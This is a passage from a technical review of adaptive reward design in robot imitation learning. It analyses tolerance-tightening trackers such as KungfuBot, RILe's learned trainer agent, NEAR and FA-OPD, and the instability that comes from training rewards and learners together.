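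Their derivation does not prove this. It assumes that $R$ is linear, which makes the inner objective convex, so setting its derivative to zero finds a minimum, whereas training maximizes the objective. With a single error, this minimum is the threshold at which the tracking reward balances the other terms. The learner gains by tracking better when its error is below the threshold, and by letting the error grow when it is above. Setting the tolerance equal to the threshold error makes the threshold as high as possible, so the formula is still a sensible heuristic.

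The formula is also circular, because the final error depends on the tolerance. KungfuBot therefore keeps a running average $\hat x$ of the learner's error and updates the tolerance at every step:

$$s\leftarrow\min(s,\hat x)$$

The tolerance starts large, shrinks as the learner improves and never grows. In the ablation, the tolerance for body positions started at 0.015 and ended between 0.0007 and 0.0025, depending on the motion. These are squared errors, so they correspond to distances of about 12 centimetres at the start and between 3 and 5 at the end.

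Xie and colleagues compared the adaptive rule with four sets of fixed tolerances. The "upper" and "lower" sets roughly match the largest and smallest values the adaptive rule reached. The table gives the average position error of the body parts in millimetres, over three training runs.

| Motion | Adaptive | Coarse | Medium | Upper | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabs | 44 | 64 | 51 | 46 | 49 |
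| Charleston dance | 95 | 119 | 84 | 87 | 359 |
| Roundhouse kick | 53 | 77 | 63 | 55 | 70 |
| Bruce Lee's pose | 196 | 239 | 470 | 251 | 158 |

The coarse set has the same values the adaptive rule starts with, so comparing the two isolates the effect of tightening, which reduced the error by 18 to 32 per cent. The adaptive rule beat every fixed set on only two of the four motions, by one to three millimetres, which could be due to chance. Its main advantage is consistency, since it was never more than 24 per cent worse than the best fixed set, while each fixed set was at least 50 per cent worse than the best on some motion.

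The ablation doesn't test a tolerance that shrinks on a preset schedule, so it supports tightening the tolerance but doesn't show that tightening has to follow the learner's error.

KungfuBot also had much lower error than two earlier humanoid trackers with fixed tolerances. On easy motions its error was 53 millimetres, compared with 234 for OmniH2O and 588 for ExBody2. Xie and colleagues credit the adaptive tolerance, but most of this gap probably has other causes, since even the coarse fixed tolerances gave an error of only 64 millimetres on the jabs, one of the easy motions.

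The policies also transferred to a real G1. In ten trials of a Tai Chi sequence, the average position error relative to the robot's pelvis was 36.6 millimetres, close to the 33.2 measured in a second simulator. The hardware test doesn't isolate the effect of the tolerance rule, because it included no policy trained with fixed tolerances.

### When one policy has many tasks

An average error is less informative when a single policy learns many tasks, because quick improvement on the easy tasks would tighten the tolerance before the policy had made any progress on the hard ones. *DexGO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving each task its own tolerance. A simulated hand must change its grip on an object while moving the object to a target position. The hand follows no demonstrations, so this is goal-reaching rather than imitation, but the reward has the same exponential form.

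DexGO defines 15 tasks, one for each combination of four skills, which include turning the object in the hand and changing the type of grasp. When the learner's success rate at a task's current tolerance passes a threshold, the tolerance drops to the next smaller value. Once the tolerances of the simpler tasks are small enough, training adds the tasks that combine them. The tolerance controls both the reward and the curriculum.

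Other work on robot hands uses similar rules. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes how DexPBT cuts its success tolerance by a tenth at a time, from 0.075 to 0.01, once the policy has succeeded three times.

Several humanoid trackers from 2026 handle large errors without a tolerance that changes during training. The *HoloMotion-2 Technical Report* (2026) lists a fixed tolerance of 0.30 metres for body positions, the same as BeyondMimic's. *HuMBLE* (2026) divides each error by a measure of how much that quantity varies within the recording, calculated before training. It also adds a quadratic penalty, whose slope grows with the error, so a learner far from the reference is still rewarded for getting closer.

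Another option is to start the learner close to the reference. *BlinkMimic* (Chen, 2026) uses a policy that outputs corrections to the recorded joint angles and initialises them near zero, so the learner begins where the tracking reward is already informative. Without this design, training took 23 per cent more rounds to reach the target return. The complete method trained a simulated G1 on 40 long clips in 3.4 minutes on one graphics processor, so fast training does not require an adaptive tolerance.

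### Energy functions learned in advance

A tolerance needs a reference frame to measure the error against. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (Diwan, Urain and colleagues, 2025) gradually tightens a reward that, like AMP's, scores short transitions without choosing a reference frame.

NEAR first adds random noise of various sizes to the recorded transitions. It then trains a network to output a score, called an energy, whose slope points from each noisy transition back towards the original. Heavy noise spreads the data widely, so the score should guide even a poor learner. Light noise gives a score that is informative only near the demonstrations but more precise there. (Energies normally fall as samples become more likely, but NEAR reverses the sign so that the learner can maximise them.)

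The network is complete before the learner starts, and the learner's behaviour never alters it. Only the choice of noise level is co-adapted:

1. Start with the heaviest noise and record the average return over the first few policy updates.
2. If the recent return rises above that level by a set percentage, switch to the next lighter noise.
3. If it falls below that level by the same percentage, switch back to heavier noise.

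Diwan and colleagues use one network for all noise levels and divide its output by the noise level, so switching levels only multiplies the energies by a constant. The constant still matters because they subtract a recent average from the reward and pass the result through a function that flattens out at both ends. With lighter noise, the reward reaches the flat parts sooner, much as it would with a smaller tolerance.

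The experiments compared NEAR with AMP on simulated humanoids, using only the learned rewards and five training runs per task. The table gives the average pose error after the motions were aligned in time.

| Motion | Clips | NEAR | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Running | 26 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Mummy walk | 1 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
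| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

NEAR roughly matched AMP on the larger datasets but did clearly worse with a single clip. Diwan and colleagues explain that NEAR has to model the whole distribution of the demonstrations, which is hard with little data, while a discriminator only has to classify. NEAR's measured smoothness was closer to the demonstrator's than AMP's was on four of the six motions. With an added task reward for reaching a target, NEAR had a higher task return than AMP for walking and running, but not for walking up to a target and punching it.

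Switching between noise levels contributed little to these results. With one fixed level, the pose error was 0.49 for walking and 0.62 for running, about the same as with switching. On the crane pose, switching reduced the error from 1.38 to 0.94, but the fixed-level runs varied so much that a few bad ones could explain the difference. The return often dropped when the noise level changed late in training. The comparison with AMP is therefore better evidence for learning the reward in advance than for adapting it.

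### From imitation to performance

A reward can also shift its emphasis between goals. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Mimic*, wanted a small humanoid to learn from crude, hand-made walking motions that would make it fall within three steps. Such a reference can show the learner that its feet should alternate, but copying it closely would prevent good walking. Their reward therefore combines an imitation score $r^I$ with a performance score $r^P$ for following speed commands:

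$$r=(1-\omega)\,r^I+\omega\,r^P$$

With both scores scaled to run from 0 to 1, the weight is

$$\omega=\begin{cases}r^P & \text{if } r^I\le r^P\\ \min\big((4r^I-3r^P)^2,\;1.5\big) & \text{if } r^I>r^P\end{cases}$$

If the learner scores 0.2 for imitation and 0.1 for performance, $\omega$ is 0.25 and imitation gets most of the weight. With scores of 0.5 and 0.8, imitation gets a weight of only 0.2. With scores of 0.8 and 0.2, $\omega$ reaches its limit of 1.5, so imitation has a weight of −0.5 and copying the bad reference lowers the reward.

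In simulation, this method outperformed three fixed weightings on the performance score, and the best fixed weighting varied by task. The robot learned to walk forwards at 0.6 metres per second, close to its physical limit, even from a reference that walked backwards. Without an imitation reward, it did not learn a reasonable gait.

This reward uses a fixed formula, so it is not strictly co-adapted. The weight depends only on the scores at the current step, which means the same state and action always earn the same reward. The emphasis shifts during training because the learner's scores change. *EaDex* (2026), a method for two-handed manipulation, changes the reward itself. It monitors progress on a reward for touching the object and lowers the weights of the imitation terms in response.

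### Why the tolerance should not loosen

If the tolerance $s$ could rise as well as fall with the learner's error $e$, a learner that stopped improving or got worse could keep the same reward. The reward $\exp(-e/s)$ is 0.37 whenever the tolerance equals the error, whether the error is 0.05 or 0.3.

Loosening can also destroy precision that the learner already has. Suppose the learner saves effort by tracking less closely, which gains it 3 units of reward per unit of error. When the error and the tolerance are both 0.05, the tracking reward falls at a rate of 7.36 per unit of error, so the learner does better by tracking closely. Then a hard part of the motion goes badly and raises the average error to 0.3. If the tolerance rises to match, the rate on the easy parts drops to 2.82, which is less than 3, so the learner gains by tracking those parts less closely too. This keeps the average error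 high and the tolerance loose.

KungfuBot's one-way rule prevents this by keeping the tolerance at 0.05 after a temporary setback. But if the learner's error really has risen to 0.3, the reward slope is only 0.05, which gives the learner little help to recover. KungfuBot reduces this risk by starting episodes at random points on the reference motion, so the learner regularly practises from states with little error. NEAR makes the opposite trade-off by returning to heavier noise when the learner gets worse, so that the learner still receives useful feedback.

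Making the task easier is a safer way to help a struggling learner than changing the reward. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026), the goals get harder when the policy completes more than half of them and easier when it completes fewer than 49 per cent.

The one-way rule can't push a learner that has settled at a mediocre level, because the tolerance stops tightening at that error. This may have happened with Bruce Lee's pose in KungfuBot's ablation, where the adaptive tolerance for body positions stopped at 0.0025, while the best-performing fixed set used 0.0003.

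### What the designer has to choose

Rewards of this kind are easier to inspect than a discriminator. An engineer can plot KungfuBot's nine tolerances during training and see which have stopped changing. The reference also provides a fixed target. Each tracking term is highest for a perfect match at every tolerance, whereas a discriminator can lower its score for a correct movement because the learner now makes it too often. This should make training steadier, although KungfuBot's experiments do not compare its reward with an adversarial one, and NEAR's drops in return show that adjusting one parameter can still disrupt training.

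A reward that tightens its tolerance as the learner improves can adapt only along the dimensions that the designer chose. A robot that walks perfectly but half a step behind the recording has large joint errors, and tightening the tolerance lowers its reward further. A discriminator that compares short transitions can accept the same walk.

Tightening only some tolerances can cause problems. *HuMI* (2026) trains humanoids to handle objects, which requires precise hand positions. Tightening only the hand tolerance neglected the coordination of the rest of the body and made the robot less stable. HuMI instead allows larger hand errors during fast movements and requires more precision only after the robot can move its whole body stably.

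## A trainer agent that learns what reward to give

A designer who tightens a tolerance during training has to choose both the tolerance and the rule for tightening it. A trainer agent replaces that rule with a policy it learns through reinforcement learning, and its actions are the rewards it gives the learner.

*RILe* (Reinforced Imitation Learning; Albaba, Christen and colleagues, 2024), presented at an ICLR workshop on robot learning in 2025, applies this idea to imitation. Albaba and colleagues argue that a discriminator is a poor guide when the demonstrator's behaviour is hard to find by chance, because its feedback reflects only whether a movement already looks right. A trainer could reward a step towards that behaviour even if the step looks nothing like the demonstrations.

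### How RILe works

In GAIL, the learner's reward is a fixed formula applied to the discriminator's output $D$. RILe puts the trainer between the two, so the discriminator's output reaches only the trainer, and the trainer decides what the learner receives. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the learner's current policy and store the trajectory.
2. Sample stored state-action pairs, have the trainer assign a reward to each, and update the learner on these rewards.
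3. Update the discriminator to separate the demonstrations from the learner's pairs.
4. Score the trainer's rewards with the updated discriminator, and update the trainer.

The trainer has a decision problem of its own. Its state is the learner's current state-action pair $(s,a)$, and its action is a number $u$ between −1 and 1, which becomes the learner's reward. The trainer's own reward is

$$r^T=\exp\big(-\lvert(2D(s,a)-1)-u\rvert\big)$$

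The expression $2D-1$ rescales the discriminator's probability $D$ to the range from −1 to 1. If $D$ is 0.2, $2D-1$ is −0.6. The trainer then receives a reward of 1 for giving the learner −0.6, 0.55 for giving 0, and 0.20 for giving +1. The next pair depends partly on the learner's policy, which the trainer cannot observe, so the trainer's decision problem is partially observed.

The paper is inconsistent about this formula. Three equations in the main text omit the minus sign, which would reward the trainer for being as far from $2D-1$ as possible, but the appendix and an ablation include it. The pseudocode instead uses the product $(2D-1)\,u$, as earlier versions of the paper did throughout. Under the product, the trainer's best action is no longer $2D-1$ but always an extreme, +1 if $D$ is above one half and −1 if it is below.

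### Can the trainer plan ahead?

Albaba and colleagues argue that the trainer can look beyond the current step because it maximises a discounted sum of future rewards. In their maze example, the learner has to get from a fixed start to a goal by imitating a single demonstration. A quarter of the way through training, the trainer gave high rewards towards the bottom right of the maze, although that was not yet the best place to go. Once the learner could reach the lower part, the high rewards moved to the top left, and later close to the goal. The rewards from GAIL and AIRL changed much less. Albaba and colleagues interpret the shifts in the trainer's rewards as a curriculum.

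However, an agent can trade a low reward now for a higher one later only if its action changes what happens next. Suppose the learner's policy and the discriminator stay fixed for a moment. The value of giving the reward $u$ is then

$$Q(s,a,u)=\exp\big(-\lvert(2D(s,a)-1)-u\rvert\big)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s',a')\big]$$

where $V$ is the most that the trainer can expect to collect from the learner's next pair onwards. The physics determines the next state $s'$, and the learner's policy determines the next action $a'$. Neither depends on $u$, because the learner does not see its reward before it acts. The second term is therefore the same for every $u$, and the best action is $u=2D-1$ whatever the discount factor. The paper's appendix also finds $2D-1$ to be the best action.

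The trainer's rewards affect the learner when it updates its policy, but in RILe's pseudocode the learner finishes a whole trajectory before any update. Each pair in the trainer's buffer therefore comes from the same policy as the pair that follows it, so the trainer's data contain no example of a reward changing what the learner did next.

Even a trainer that could foresee the learner's updates would have little reason to improve the imitation. In the earlier two-action example, the demonstrator picks A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. The table shows the most a trainer can earn per step with an optimal discriminator as the learner's probabilities change.

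| Learner's A / B | $2D-1$ for A, B | Trainer's best reward, exponential formula | Trainer's best reward, product formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 / 0.8 | +0.60, −0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | +0.14, −0.33 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | −0.06, +0.33 | 1 | 0.09 |

With the exponential formula, the trainer can get a reward of 1 per step no matter how well the learner imitates, and a far-sighted trainer would gain only from longer episodes. With the product, the trainer gets no reward once the learner matches the demonstrator, so a far-sighted trainer would do best by keeping the learner distinguishable from the demonstrator.

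The formulas do not support Albaba and colleagues' description of the learning as cooperative, in contrast to the adversarial relationship between a learner and a discriminator. An optimal trainer's reward is the discriminator's output in a different form, and it penalises the demonstrator's most frequent action as soon as the learner picks it slightly too often. They also call GAIL's discriminator "policy-agnostic", although its output depends on the learner's policy.

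In terms of the logit $\ell$, the trainer's best action is

$$2D-1=\tanh(\ell/2)$$

This reward is a bounded version of AIRL's logit reward. It equals −0.76, 0 and 0.76 at logits of −2, 0 and +2. With an optimal discriminator, it equals AMP's least-squares score.

A real trainer never reaches its optimum exactly, and it could still help in other ways. Its rewards stay between −1 and 1, whereas GAIL's reward has no upper limit and is 6.9 when $D$ is 0.999. The trainer also learns gradually, so its output lags behind the discriminator and averages out some of the discriminator's fluctuations. It might also influence the learner's updates in a useful way that its own reward does not measure, although the method is not designed to do this.

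This makes the maze results harder to interpret. As the learner reaches a new area, an updated discriminator lowers $D$ there and leaves it high in places that only the demonstrator has visited. The high rewards would move even if the trainer only copied the discriminator. Albaba and colleagues plotted the trainer's output for RILe and the discriminator's output for GAIL, but not the output of RILe's own discriminator, which would show what the trainer had added.

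An earlier version of the paper used a maze in which the noisy demonstration crossed a lava tile. Learners trained with GAIL, AIRL and IQ-Learn got stuck or walked into the lava, while RILe's learner went around it and rejoined the demonstrated path. Albaba and colleagues attribute this detour to the trainer's freedom to depart from the discriminator's output. But the demonstrator visited the lava tile, so an ideal trainer would give a high reward for stepping on it. The detour must therefore come from something else, such as the trainer's approximation errors or the learner's own planning.

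### Keeping the training stable

Adding a third network that learns at the same time makes training less stable, and RILe uses three measures against this.

The most important measure is to freeze the trainer partway through, once the network that predicts its returns has converged, so that the learner then trains on a fixed reward. Albaba and colleagues report that if the trainer kept learning, it would overfit to small fluctuations in the learner's behaviour and start to penalise good movements. They acknowledge that freezing stops the trainer from adapting. This limits how much of RILe's success they can attribute to continual adaptation.

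The timing of the freeze also matters. If the trainer in the two-action example froze when the learner was picking A 60 per cent of the time, the rewards would stay at +0.14 for A and −0.33 for B. A learner with an entropy weight of 0.2 would eventually pick A 92 per cent of the time, well above the demonstrator's 80 per cent. A trainer that was still learning would correct this.

RILe also gives the trainer a smaller memory than the learner, about 16,000 samples compared with a million, so that the trainer learns mainly from recent behaviour. It makes the learner explore more, which shows the trainer a wider range of behaviour. In the best settings, the learner takes a random action one time in five.

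RILe is also more sensitive than the other methods to the discriminator's settings. A discriminator that is larger or updates more often quickly becomes confident about every sample, so its output gives the trainer little information. This problem, called saturation, also affects GAIL, and adding a trainer does not remove it.

When Albaba and colleagues replaced part of the data in the trainer's and learner's buffers with demonstrations, training sped up but final performance was worse. With only demonstrations in the buffer, performance dropped sharply. They conclude that the trainer needs to see the learner's current behaviour. The formula for the trainer's reward suggests a reason, since $D$ is usually high on demonstration samples and a trainer that sees nothing else can learn to give a high reward to everything.

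### Results on simulated robots

The largest experiment used seven tasks from the LocoMuJoCo benchmark. A simulated body walks in all seven and carries a load in three. Training used eight random seeds and eight starting positions, and testing used new seeds and positions. The table gives the test scores, on a scale where the demonstrator scores 1,000. The last two columns show results with the ordinary discriminator replaced by the one from a method called DRAIL, which is built from a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators.

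| Task | GAIL | RILe | GAIL with DRAIL's discriminator | RILe with DRAIL's discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, walking | 793 | 871 | 834 | 899 |
| Talos, walking | 442 | 842 | 788 | 897 |
| Unitree H1, walking | 950 | 966 | 941 | 996 |
| Humanoid, walking | 181 | 831 | 815 | 528 |
| Atlas, carrying | 669 | 851 | 517 | 317 |
| Talos, carrying | 186 | 220 | 837 | 840 |
| Unitree H1, carrying | 635 | 788 | 797 | 910 |
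| Average | 551 | 767 | 790 | 769 |

RILe beat GAIL on every task, by 16 to 650 points. The last two columns are less favourable to the trainer. Giving GAIL a better discriminator raised its average by 239 points, slightly more than the 216 points gained by adding a trainer. With the better discriminator, adding the trainer improved scores on five tasks but lowered the average by 20 points because scores fell sharply on the other two. The trainer may therefore mostly compensate for a weak discriminator. This comparison is not conclusive, since Albaba and colleagues took DRAIL's settings from an unrelated hand-rotation task instead of tuning them for walking.

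The paper also reports validation scores, which use the same seeds and starting positions as training. In validation, GAIL beats RILe on both Atlas tasks, by 919 to 895 for walking and 974 to 890 for carrying. RILe therefore leads on Atlas only from unfamiliar starting positions. For Talos carrying a load, RILe's score drops from 503 in validation to 220 in the test.

The scores for another baseline, GAIfO, are unreliable. GAIfO is a variant of GAIL whose discriminator compares changes of state and does not use actions. Five of its seven test scores differ between the main text and the appendix. For the walking humanoid, one table has 706 and the other has 292. GAIfO's average is better than GAIL's in the main text, at 629, but worse in the appendix, at 490.

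A second set of experiments used four standard MuJoCo tasks with 25 demonstrations each:

| Task | RILe | GAIL | AIRL | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 5,928 | 5,709 | 5,623 | 327 |
| Walker2d | 4,435 | 4,906 | 4,823 | 270 |
| Hopper | 3,417 | 3,361 | 3,014 | 310 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,205 | 4,173 | 3,991 | 755 |

RILe has a large advantage only on the half-cheetah. Its advantage is small on the humanoid and Hopper, and both GAIL and AIRL beat it on Walker2d. Each score comes from a single training run, after which Albaba and colleagues tested the policy with ten random seeds. Their error ranges therefore measure variation between tests of one trained policy, but not variation between training runs. Adversarial methods can vary a lot between training runs, so even the half-cheetah result needs repeating.

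IQ-Learn trains a single value function that defines both the reward and the policy, so it needs no discriminator. Its low scores in the table should not count in RILe's favour, because Albaba and colleagues say they could not replicate its published results with the official code and settings. In the experiment that mixed in demonstrations, they used the published scores instead.

RILe performed well with noisy demonstrations. With one humanoid demonstration and heavy noise on the recorded actions, its score fell from 5,681 to 5,154, while GAIL's fell from 5,430 to 902. But AIRL has no trainer, and its score fell only from 5,276 to 4,589, so a trainer isn't necessary for tolerating this noise. Two methods designed for imperfect demonstrations scored about 600 even without noise, which suggests they were not working properly in this set-up.

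Albaba and colleagues also measured how the reward changed while a simulated H1 learned to walk, using the same learner settings for RILe and GAIL. On a fixed set of demonstration states, RILe's rewards changed more than GAIL's. They consider this an advantage, but an unstable reward would also change a lot. They then compared each learned reward with the environment's reward for speed and stability. RILe's correlation with it stayed positive, while GAIL's soon turned negative, which they attribute to saturation. Freezing the trainer could also explain the difference, because a frozen reward cannot start penalizing a good movement that the learner has begun to make too often.

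None of these experiments includes a tracking reward, which clearly beat GAIL in the benchmark's own tests. RILe also seems to have no public reviews or published replies.

### Training a new learner on the frozen trainer

Albaba and colleagues tested whether the trainer's reward works for a learner other than the one it was trained alongside. They trained RILe and AIRL on the humanoid, froze the learned rewards, and used each one to train a new learner from scratch, with random noise added to the new learner's actions.

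| Reward from | No noise | Mild noise | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| RILe | 5,748 | 5,201 | 5,196 |
| AIRL | 5,334 | 5,005 | 4,967 |

Both rewards can train a new learner, and RILe's gives the higher score at every noise level. In the paper's results, RILe's score falls more as the noise increases, by 552 points (10 per cent) compared with 367 points (7 per cent) for AIRL's, although the paper states that AIRL's reward loses more performance.

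RILe's reward is reusable even though $2D-1$ is zero everywhere once the learner matches the demonstrator. This may be because the trainer stopped learning before that point, or because the learner never matched the demonstrator closely enough for the reward to become flat. A GAIL discriminator saved partway through training might work just as well, but the test did not include one. The noise also changes the dynamics only slightly, so the result does not show that the reward would transfer to a different body or task.

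### The missing comparison

RILe differs from GAIL in at least four ways: the formula that turns $D$ into a reward, the smoothing, the extra exploration and the freeze. Any of these could explain RILe's better scores, even if the trainer makes no useful decisions. Chirra and colleagues changed only the formula in adversarial imitation and found that this can have a large effect.

A simple control to separate these explanations would train GAIL with a reward of $2D-1$, averaged over recent versions of the discriminator, using RILe's exploration settings and freezing point. If this version matched RILe, the trainer would be a compute-heavy way to smooth a discriminator. If RILe still did better, the trainer must be contributing something the analysis above leaves out. Albaba and colleagues do not report such a run.

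### Rewarding the trainer for the learner's progress

A trainer has a reason to plan ahead if its own reward depends on how well the learner performs after an update. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Training Wheels*, built one of this kind for robots that learn without demonstrations. Their learner receives a primary reward for reaching a target, plus several hand-written auxiliary rewards:

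$$r=r_{\text{primary}}+\sum_k w_k\,r_k$$

The auxiliary rewards encourage behavior such as moving towards the target or staying level. The trainer's action is the set of weights $w_k$, each between 0 and 1. The trainer chooses them based on a record of recent weights and how much the learner received from each part of the reward.

Each step for this trainer is a whole round of the learner's training. The trainer sets the weights, the learner practises and updates its policy, and the trainer receives the learner's primary reward. In the pseudocode, the learner practises before it updates, so the new weights cannot affect the primary reward until the next round. A trainer that ignored the future would learn nothing about which weights to choose. In RILe, by contrast, ignoring the future would not change the best action.

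Wang and colleagues compared their trainer to fixed weights chosen by an expert and to weights that changed at random. The table gives success rates.

| Task | Trainer | Expert's fixed weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation in narrow spaces, simulated | 82.7% | 80.3% | 76.2% |
| Driving over rough ground, simulated | 76.7% | 34.4% | 12.2% |
| Driving over rocks, real vehicle | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

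The gain in navigation is about the size of the reported variation, but the gain on rough ground is large. The control with random weights shows that changing the reward is not enough by itself. During training on rough ground, the trainer lowered the weight on progress from 0.45 to 0.32 and raised the weights on speed and on not stalling from 0.52 to 0.65. Wang and colleagues did not test the trainer's final or average weights as constants, so the improvement might come from finding better weights rather than from changing them over time.

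Meta-gradients can achieve something similar without a second agent. In 2018, Zheng, Oh and Singh used them to learn an intrinsic reward, a bonus added to the task's own reward. Let $\theta$ be the learner's parameters and $\eta$ the parameters of the bonus. The learner first takes an ordinary step of size $\alpha$ on the combined reward, and the algorithm then works out how a different bonus would have changed the task return after that step:

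$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha\,\nabla_\theta J_\eta(\theta),\qquad \frac{dJ_{\text{task}}(\theta')}{d\eta}=\nabla_{\theta'}J_{\text{task}}(\theta')\cdot\frac{\partial\theta'}{\partial\eta}$$

The trainer agent raises the bonus for an action if a larger bonus would have led to a better policy. This directly measures how the reward affects the learner's updates, but only those that the calculation covers.

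Both methods need a task reward to judge the learner, but a learner that has only demonstrations has no such reward. A trainer for imitation could instead receive a reward for how much closer each update brings the learner's behaviour to the demonstrations. That would make the trainer cooperative in the sense Albaba and colleagues intend, but each of its decisions would require a round of training, so it would have far fewer examples to learn from than RILe's trainer, which makes a decision at every step.

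### A teacher that gives both rewards and actions

*Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the extra capacity into the discriminator. Its method, FA-OPD, uses a flow-matching model as a teacher. Such a model generates data by moving random noise step by step towards a realistic sample, along directions that a network has learned. The network's error on a state-action pair tends to be small if the pair resembles its training data.

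The teacher learns from both the demonstrations and the learner's behaviour, with a label that tells it which of the two it is modelling. Each pair therefore gets two errors, $e_E$ under the demonstrator's label and $e_\pi$ under the learner's. These errors define the discriminator, and its logit becomes the learner's reward:

$$D=\frac{\exp(-e_E/\tau)}{\exp(-e_E/\tau)+\exp(-e_\pi/\tau)},\qquad r=\log\frac{D}{1-D}=\frac{e_\pi-e_E}{\tau}$$

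With $\tau=0.1$, errors of 0.2 and 0.3 give a reward of 1 and a $D$ of 0.73. Errors of 0.2 and 0.7 give a reward of 5 and a $D$ of 0.993. Dividing by $\tau=0.1$ pushes $D$ toward 0 or 1 because it multiplies every difference by ten, although Wan and colleagues say that dividing by $\tau$ keeps $D$ away from those values.

The same teacher also suggests an action for each state the learner visits, and the learner receives a penalty for the squared distance between the two actions. This resembles DAgger, except that the teacher has learned from the demonstrations and may be wrong. The two signals can compensate for each other's weaknesses. The reward lets the learner improve over whole episodes but may be unreliable far from the demonstrations, while the suggested actions keep the learner near familiar behaviour. In the ablations, balancing the two signals worked better than using the reward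 alone or heavily emphasising the suggested actions, so the reward accounts for only part of FA-OPD's success.

Wan and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks, with four training runs each. It had the best final result on all but one, in which an ant-like robot walks to a goal along a simple path that the demonstrations already cover. It was also less sensitive to changes in the starting and goal positions. On a task where a robot hand turns an object, its success rate stayed above 95 per cent when these positions varied 1.5 times as much as in the demonstrations. GAIL's rate fell from about 91 to nearly 50 per cent with only a little extra variation.

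They also trained a simulated walker on demonstrations of varying quality and compared FA-OPD with behaviour cloning with a diffusion model. The table gives average returns.

| Demonstrator | Diffusion cloning | FA-OPD |
|---|---|---|
| 265 | 247 | 99 |
| 1,966 | 1,270 | 2,093 |
| 2,662 | 1,710 | 2,618 |
| 4,654 | 1,815 | 4,061 |
| 5,357 | 2,091 | 4,287 |

FA-OPD is far ahead at every demonstrator level except the worst, where cloning does better. Wan and colleagues explain that near-novice demonstrations give the discriminator nothing useful to learn. They say FA-OPD surpasses the demonstrator at two of these levels, but the table shows this at only one, where the lead of 127 points is smaller than the variation between runs. The test also leaves out GAIL and the other adversarial methods, so it is better evidence for practising with a learned reward than for this particular teacher.

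Wan and colleagues also argue that the teacher must keep learning alongside the learner. They report that a teacher trained in advance and then frozen gives poorly calibrated scores as the learner's behaviour changes. RILe's trainer, however, worked better when frozen partway through training. These findings are compatible because a teacher frozen at the outset has learned nothing from this learner's mistakes, whereas RILe's trainer has already trained on many of them when it is frozen.

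## Why joint training becomes unstable and what steadies it

RILe avoids some instability by freezing its trainer partway through training. Methods that keep changing the reward until the end need other safeguards, because joint training can fail in four ways: the learner's predictions of future reward can go out of date, the discriminator can saturate, the learner and the discriminator can cycle without converging, and the learner can end up reproducing only a few of the demonstrated behaviours.

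### Predictions that go out of date

Algorithms that reuse old experience, such as SAC, train a network called a critic to predict the return from each state and action. The critic's training target is the reward for one step plus its own discounted prediction for the next step. When the reward changes, all these predictions can become wrong at once, and the correction spreads back only one step at a time.

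Suppose a learner earns GAIL's reward of 0.69 at every step of an endless task, with a discount factor of 0.99. The critic should then predict a total discounted reward of 69. If a discriminator update lowers $D$ from 0.5 to 0.4, the reward drops to 0.51 and the correct prediction to 51. But one full round of critic updates lowers the prediction only from 69 to 68.8. Closing half the gap takes 69 rounds, and the discriminator will have changed again long before then.

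Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, point out that off-policy critics can diverge even under a fixed reward, and that a moving reward makes this worse. Their method stores past experience without rewards and uses the latest discriminator to compute each sample's reward during training. *PEBBLE* (2021), which learns a reward from human feedback, relabels all past experience after every reward update, and this made learning more stable and much more successful. Relabelling removes obsolete rewards from the data, but the critic's predictions still lag behind the current reward. Blondé and colleagues also tried rescaling returns with statistics gathered throughout training. This did worse on Hopper and Walker, which they attribute to obsolete rewards in the statistics.

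PPO is less prone to this problem because it trains only on fresh experience. It therefore needs far more experience, but this matters less when thousands of simulated robots can run in parallel.

### Saturation and collapse

A saturated discriminator gives a $D$ near zero to almost everything the learner does. If the learner improves enough to raise $D$ tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01, GAIL's reward rises by only 0.009, which random variation or a small penalty for effort can easily hide. The logit would rise by 2.3, which is large enough to detect but may be misleading. A discriminator this confident may have found an incidental difference between the demonstrations and the learner's behavior, such as noise in the recordings, and its score then has little to do with the quality of the movement.

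Collapse happens because a learner's first attempts at a new behaviour score badly, as in the AMP example of walking and dancing. The choice of reward can also make collapse more likely. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) notes that AIRL's logit reward penalises extra behaviour much more heavily than missing behaviour, while GAIL's reward treats the two symmetrically.

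For example, suppose a demonstrator walks half the time and dances the other half. One learner only walks, while another does both equally often but spends 1 per cent of its time on a movement the demonstrator never makes. With an optimal discriminator, the divergence behind the logit reward is 0.69 for the first learner and infinite for the second. GAIL's divergence is 0.43 for the first and 0.007 for the second. A collapsed learner can have smooth training curves, so stable training is not evidence that it has learned everything in the demonstrations.

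### Going round in circles

Cycling can occur even when both sides have exact information. In a very small imitation game, the demonstrator always produces the number 0, the learner produces $x$, and the opponent charges a cost of $y$ per unit. The learner lowers $xy$ by changing $x$, and the opponent raises it by changing $y$. The solution is $x=y=0$. With steps of size $\eta$, taken by both sides at once,

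$$x\leftarrow x-\eta y,\qquad y\leftarrow y+\eta x$$

With $\eta=0.1$, the first two steps from (1, 0) lead to (1, 0.1) and then (0.99, 0.2). When $x$ reaches zero, $y$ is at its largest, so the learner overshoots. Each step is at right angles to the line from the current point to the solution, so by Pythagoras the squared distance from the solution grows by a factor of $1+\eta^2=1.01$, and the distance by 1.005. After 100 steps the distance is 1.64.

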